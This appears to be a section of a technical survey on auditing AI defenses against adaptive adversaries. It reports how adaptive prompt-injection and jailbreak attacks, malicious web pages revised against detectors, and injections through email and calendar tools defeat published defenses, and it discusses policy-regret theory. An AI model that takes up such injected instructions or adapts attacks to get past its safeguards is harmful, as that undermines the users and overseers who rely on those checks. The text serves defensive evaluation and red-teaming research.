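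The Progent defense enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the language model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard attacks on Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a proof, because the researchers tested only one adaptive attack, which they wrote by hand. With Progent in place, the agent completed only about half as many tasks as before in two of the three applications, and the defended runs made about 15 times as many calls to the model.

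### What a learning adversary adds

A replacement guarantees nothing outside its stated set, and an adversary that keeps learning may find attacks there. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studies KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human but loses to a simple strategy involving circular groups of stones. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to its training, and the program stopped losing to the original attacker. The researchers then continued training the attacker against the new version, using 8% as much compute as the defense. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, though its strategy barely changed. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness and won 91% of its games, although it did worse when KataGo searched further ahead.

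A learning adversary can also exploit features that nobody listed, as nonlinear probes do after linear erasure. The variety of its attacks depends on whether its opponent keeps learning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks against a frozen defender, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when the defender kept learning.

Training against a fixed adversary also doesn't get harder as the model improves. Once the model resists every attack on a fixed list, it has almost nothing more to learn from them. Liu and colleagues' defender quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its fixed training attacks, but did worse on other benchmarks than a defender trained against a learning attacker. The second defender struggled at first because its attacker was improving too.

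The adversary's successes are also useful as data. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that don't know what an attacker can do and see only the attacks that succeed. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate rules for classifying inputs, and at least one is right on everything the attacker can produce. The system takes a majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes so far. When an attack succeeds, the developer discards the rules that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. The attacker can succeed at most nine times, because a tenth success would leave less than one rule.

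For larger classes of rules, the *Littlestone dimension* replaces this count. It is the largest number of mistakes that a sequence of examples can force on the best possible learner. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner with access to a perfect attacker can become robust without knowing the set if and only if this dimension is finite. The dimension is infinite even for rules of the form "positive above some threshold" if the threshold can be any real number. If the attacker is imperfect, their guarantee covers only future attacks from that same attacker, and only if it doesn't adapt.

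Training against a learning adversary isn't enough by itself either. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo was good at beating attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker beat it 90% of the time with 26% as much training compute as KataGo. A separately trained attacker won 81% of its games with less than 5% as much. Both attackers won less often when KataGo searched further ahead.

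### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Online learning theory describes precisely what a fixed list leaves out. In each round $t$, a learner makes a choice $x_t$ and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. For example, a developer might choose which defense to run each week, and the loss would be the share of attacks that succeed. An *adaptive* adversary can use the whole history of choices, so the loss is $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$. An *oblivious* adversary ignores earlier choices, so the loss is $f_t(x_t)$.

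The usual measure of success is the regret introduced earlier, here written with $y$ for the fixed choice:

$$\max_y\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)\Big]$$

The second term imagines that the learner had played $y$ while the adversary went on reacting to what the learner really did. This makes sense for an oblivious adversary, which doesn't react, but for an adaptive one it describes a situation that could never occur. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore propose *policy regret*, which lets the adversary react to the alternative as well:

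$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\Big]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Policy regret can be large even when ordinary regret is zero. Suppose a developer picks defense A or B at random in the first week. If it picks A, every attack succeeds from the second week on, whatever the developer does later. If it picks B, no attack ever succeeds. Over 101 weeks the expected loss is 50, while always running B would have led to no loss, so the policy regret is 50. The ordinary regret is 0 because switching defenses later would not have helped.

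The same construction works against every learning algorithm, because some first choice must have a positive probability $p$, and an adversary that punishes this choice forever causes a policy regret of $p(T-1)$. So no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ against every adaptive adversary. The adversary in the proof is artificial, but early choices can have permanent effects in practice, as when someone copies a model's weights in the first week and keeps them.

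Learning becomes possible if the adversary reacts only to the last $m$ choices. Arora and colleagues hold each choice for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$, and give an ordinary learning algorithm the average loss of each block. If that algorithm has regret $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

With $R(J)=\sqrt J$, $m=1$, a million rounds and blocks of 100, the regret bound is 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. A developer comparing defenses should run each one long enough for attackers to respond before judging it.

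Low policy regret can even require high ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with rewards in place of losses. If a player's last two actions were the same, it earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns nothing. Playing the same action forever earns ½ per round, and no strategy has a higher long-run average. Its ordinary regret is still ½ per round, because switching in any single round would have earned 1. The conflict disappears if both players use low-regret learning rules whose choices depend only weakly on recent moves, but a real attacker need not use such a rule.

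A stored attack list is an oblivious adversary, because people wrote the prompts before the defense existed. Testing on it estimates how well a defense works against attackers who don't adapt to it, and can even rank defenses in the wrong order. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares two defenses for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One reminds the model of its safety obligations, and the other, *spotlighting*, tells it to treat part of the prompt as data. Stored attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the reminder and 7.0% against spotlighting, a difference well within chance. Adaptive attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time against the reminder and 31.3% against spotlighting, so a developer who chose by the stored results could easily have picked spotlighting, the weaker defense.

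### What adaptive tests have found

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with stored attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks on circuit breakers succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench. The researchers also bypassed one detector in every case, although it was trained with a min-max objective intended to prepare it for adaptive attacks.

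These percentages show that the original figures were far below the worst case. They aren't estimates of how often real attacks succeed, and they can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large computing budget, chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, and mostly used that defense's own benchmark.

Google DeepMind found a similar gap in its own model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test using 1,799 stored prompts with injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which had been trained on such attacks. New attacks optimized against Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 53.6% of the time through an email tool, which had appeared in the defensive training, and 94.6% through a calendar tool, which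 had not. The comparison isn't exact because the stored prompts covered other tools and more kinds of data, but the stored test alone would have overstated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

Other studies report smaller gaps. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defenses that stored attacks rarely got past. The researchers ran the adaptive tests on only 40 cases, which they chose because they were vulnerable, so that figure probably overstates the gap.

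The November 2026 results on web agents need more careful reading. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker could revise a malicious page for up to 10 rounds after seeing how the defense responded. On average, adaptive attacks succeeded 91.99% of the time against 11 defenses for agents that read a page's code as well as its image, and 91.87% of the time against 10 defenses for agents that see only the image. The table shows selected defenses:

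| Defense | Code and image, fixed pages | Code and image, adaptive | Image only, fixed pages | Image only, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

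Most of the defenses had already failed on the fixed pages, so the high averages are weak evidence about the effect of adaptation. The clearest evidence is the large rise for SnapGuard and the rises for DeAction and the worked examples on image-only agents. All these figures come from one 8-billion-parameter agent. The adapted pages also worked on two other agents without further changes, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%.

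Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, which reduced the attack success rate to 0%. However, its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for image-only agents and 76.7% for the others. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 0% also appears to refer to a fixed set of pages, so it doesn't show how the retrained detector would do against an attacker that adapts to it.

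### An audit of the replacement

An audit should begin with attacks inside the stated set. If the replacement has a certificate, a single successful attack means the code is wrong or the deployed model doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. For a surrogate, the attacks' success rate is a lower bound on the worst case within the set.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns against relying only on the attacks used in training, since a model may have overfitted to them. It also suggests trying a new attack on a deliberately broken model, where failure would show that the attack itself is at fault. Stored attacks still belong in the audit, since they did better than adaptive versions in 8 of 24 comparisons on Gemini 2.0. This may be because the defense gave the adaptive search little useful feedback.

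The next step is to test attacks outside the set that the guarantee covers. For the linear classifier, this means allowing changes of 0.2 when the guarantee stops at 0.1. For an eraser, it means using nonlinear probes, and for a language model, kinds of disguise not seen in training. A successful attack doesn't contradict the certificate, but it shows that the set was too small for this use. If the success rate jumps just past the boundary, the developer needs a larger set or some way to keep such inputs from reaching the model. If it rises slowly, the model has learned something more general than the objective required, although nobody has proved how far that extends. The developer should also measure refusals and false alarms on harmless inputs, because without those measurements a detector like the retrained WARD-2B will look perfect.

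Then the auditor raises the attacker's budget until the results level off. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is about 99%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the budgets before the test and reporting the results for all of them, so that a developer can't pick a favorable one afterward. Some attempts require much more computation than others, so *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots success against compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses small budgets to predict how many attempts would reach a given success rate, such as 90%. The prediction assumes that the attacker keeps sampling in the same way, so it may not hold for a new kind of attack.

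If the attacker's success rate keeps rising with its budget, any figure for the model's robustness needs the budget stated beside it. A plateau is more encouraging, but the attacker may just be stuck. Three intermediate KataGo versions seemed unusually hard to beat until the final attacker beat them all. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training. An auditor should therefore restart the attacker from different points and try a different type of attack before trusting a plateau.

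On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in their competition collectively succeeded on every case. More than 500 people took part, so the comparison partly reflects how much effort went into each method.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts and didn't level off even after this many. The participants knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would, so these rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary use.

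If people succeed where the automated search had leveled off, the search leveled off because of its own limits, not because the model was robust. Their successes show which attacks the stated set left out. If skilled people who have enough time and know how the defense works also fail, the evidence for the replacement is much stronger.

The last step is to train a second model against a live adversary with the same total compute, including whatever the adversary uses. Both models should start from the same base and face new attackers that neither met in training. Liu and colleagues come close to this comparison. With added fine-tuning on ordinary answers, training an 8-billion-parameter model took 3 hours 35 minutes on fixed attacks and 3 hours 32 minutes with self-play. On a 14-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded less often after self-play than after fixed training on WildJailbreak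 (37.2% versus 50.5%) and HarmBench (6.4% versus 8.4%), and about equally often on DAN. But these benchmarks use stored attacks. The main tests with adaptive attackers compare self-play only with the original model, so they don't show how much of its advantage over fixed training would remain against such attackers.

If the model trained with the live adversary does clearly better against new attackers, the difference is an estimate of what the replacement lost. If the two do equally well, the live adversary contributed little at that budget, and the simpler objective is preferable. The replacement could also do better, for example because the two-player training was unstable. If both models fail often, as KataGo did under both kinds of training, putting the adversary back won't solve the problem, and the developer has to limit the harm a successful attack can do.
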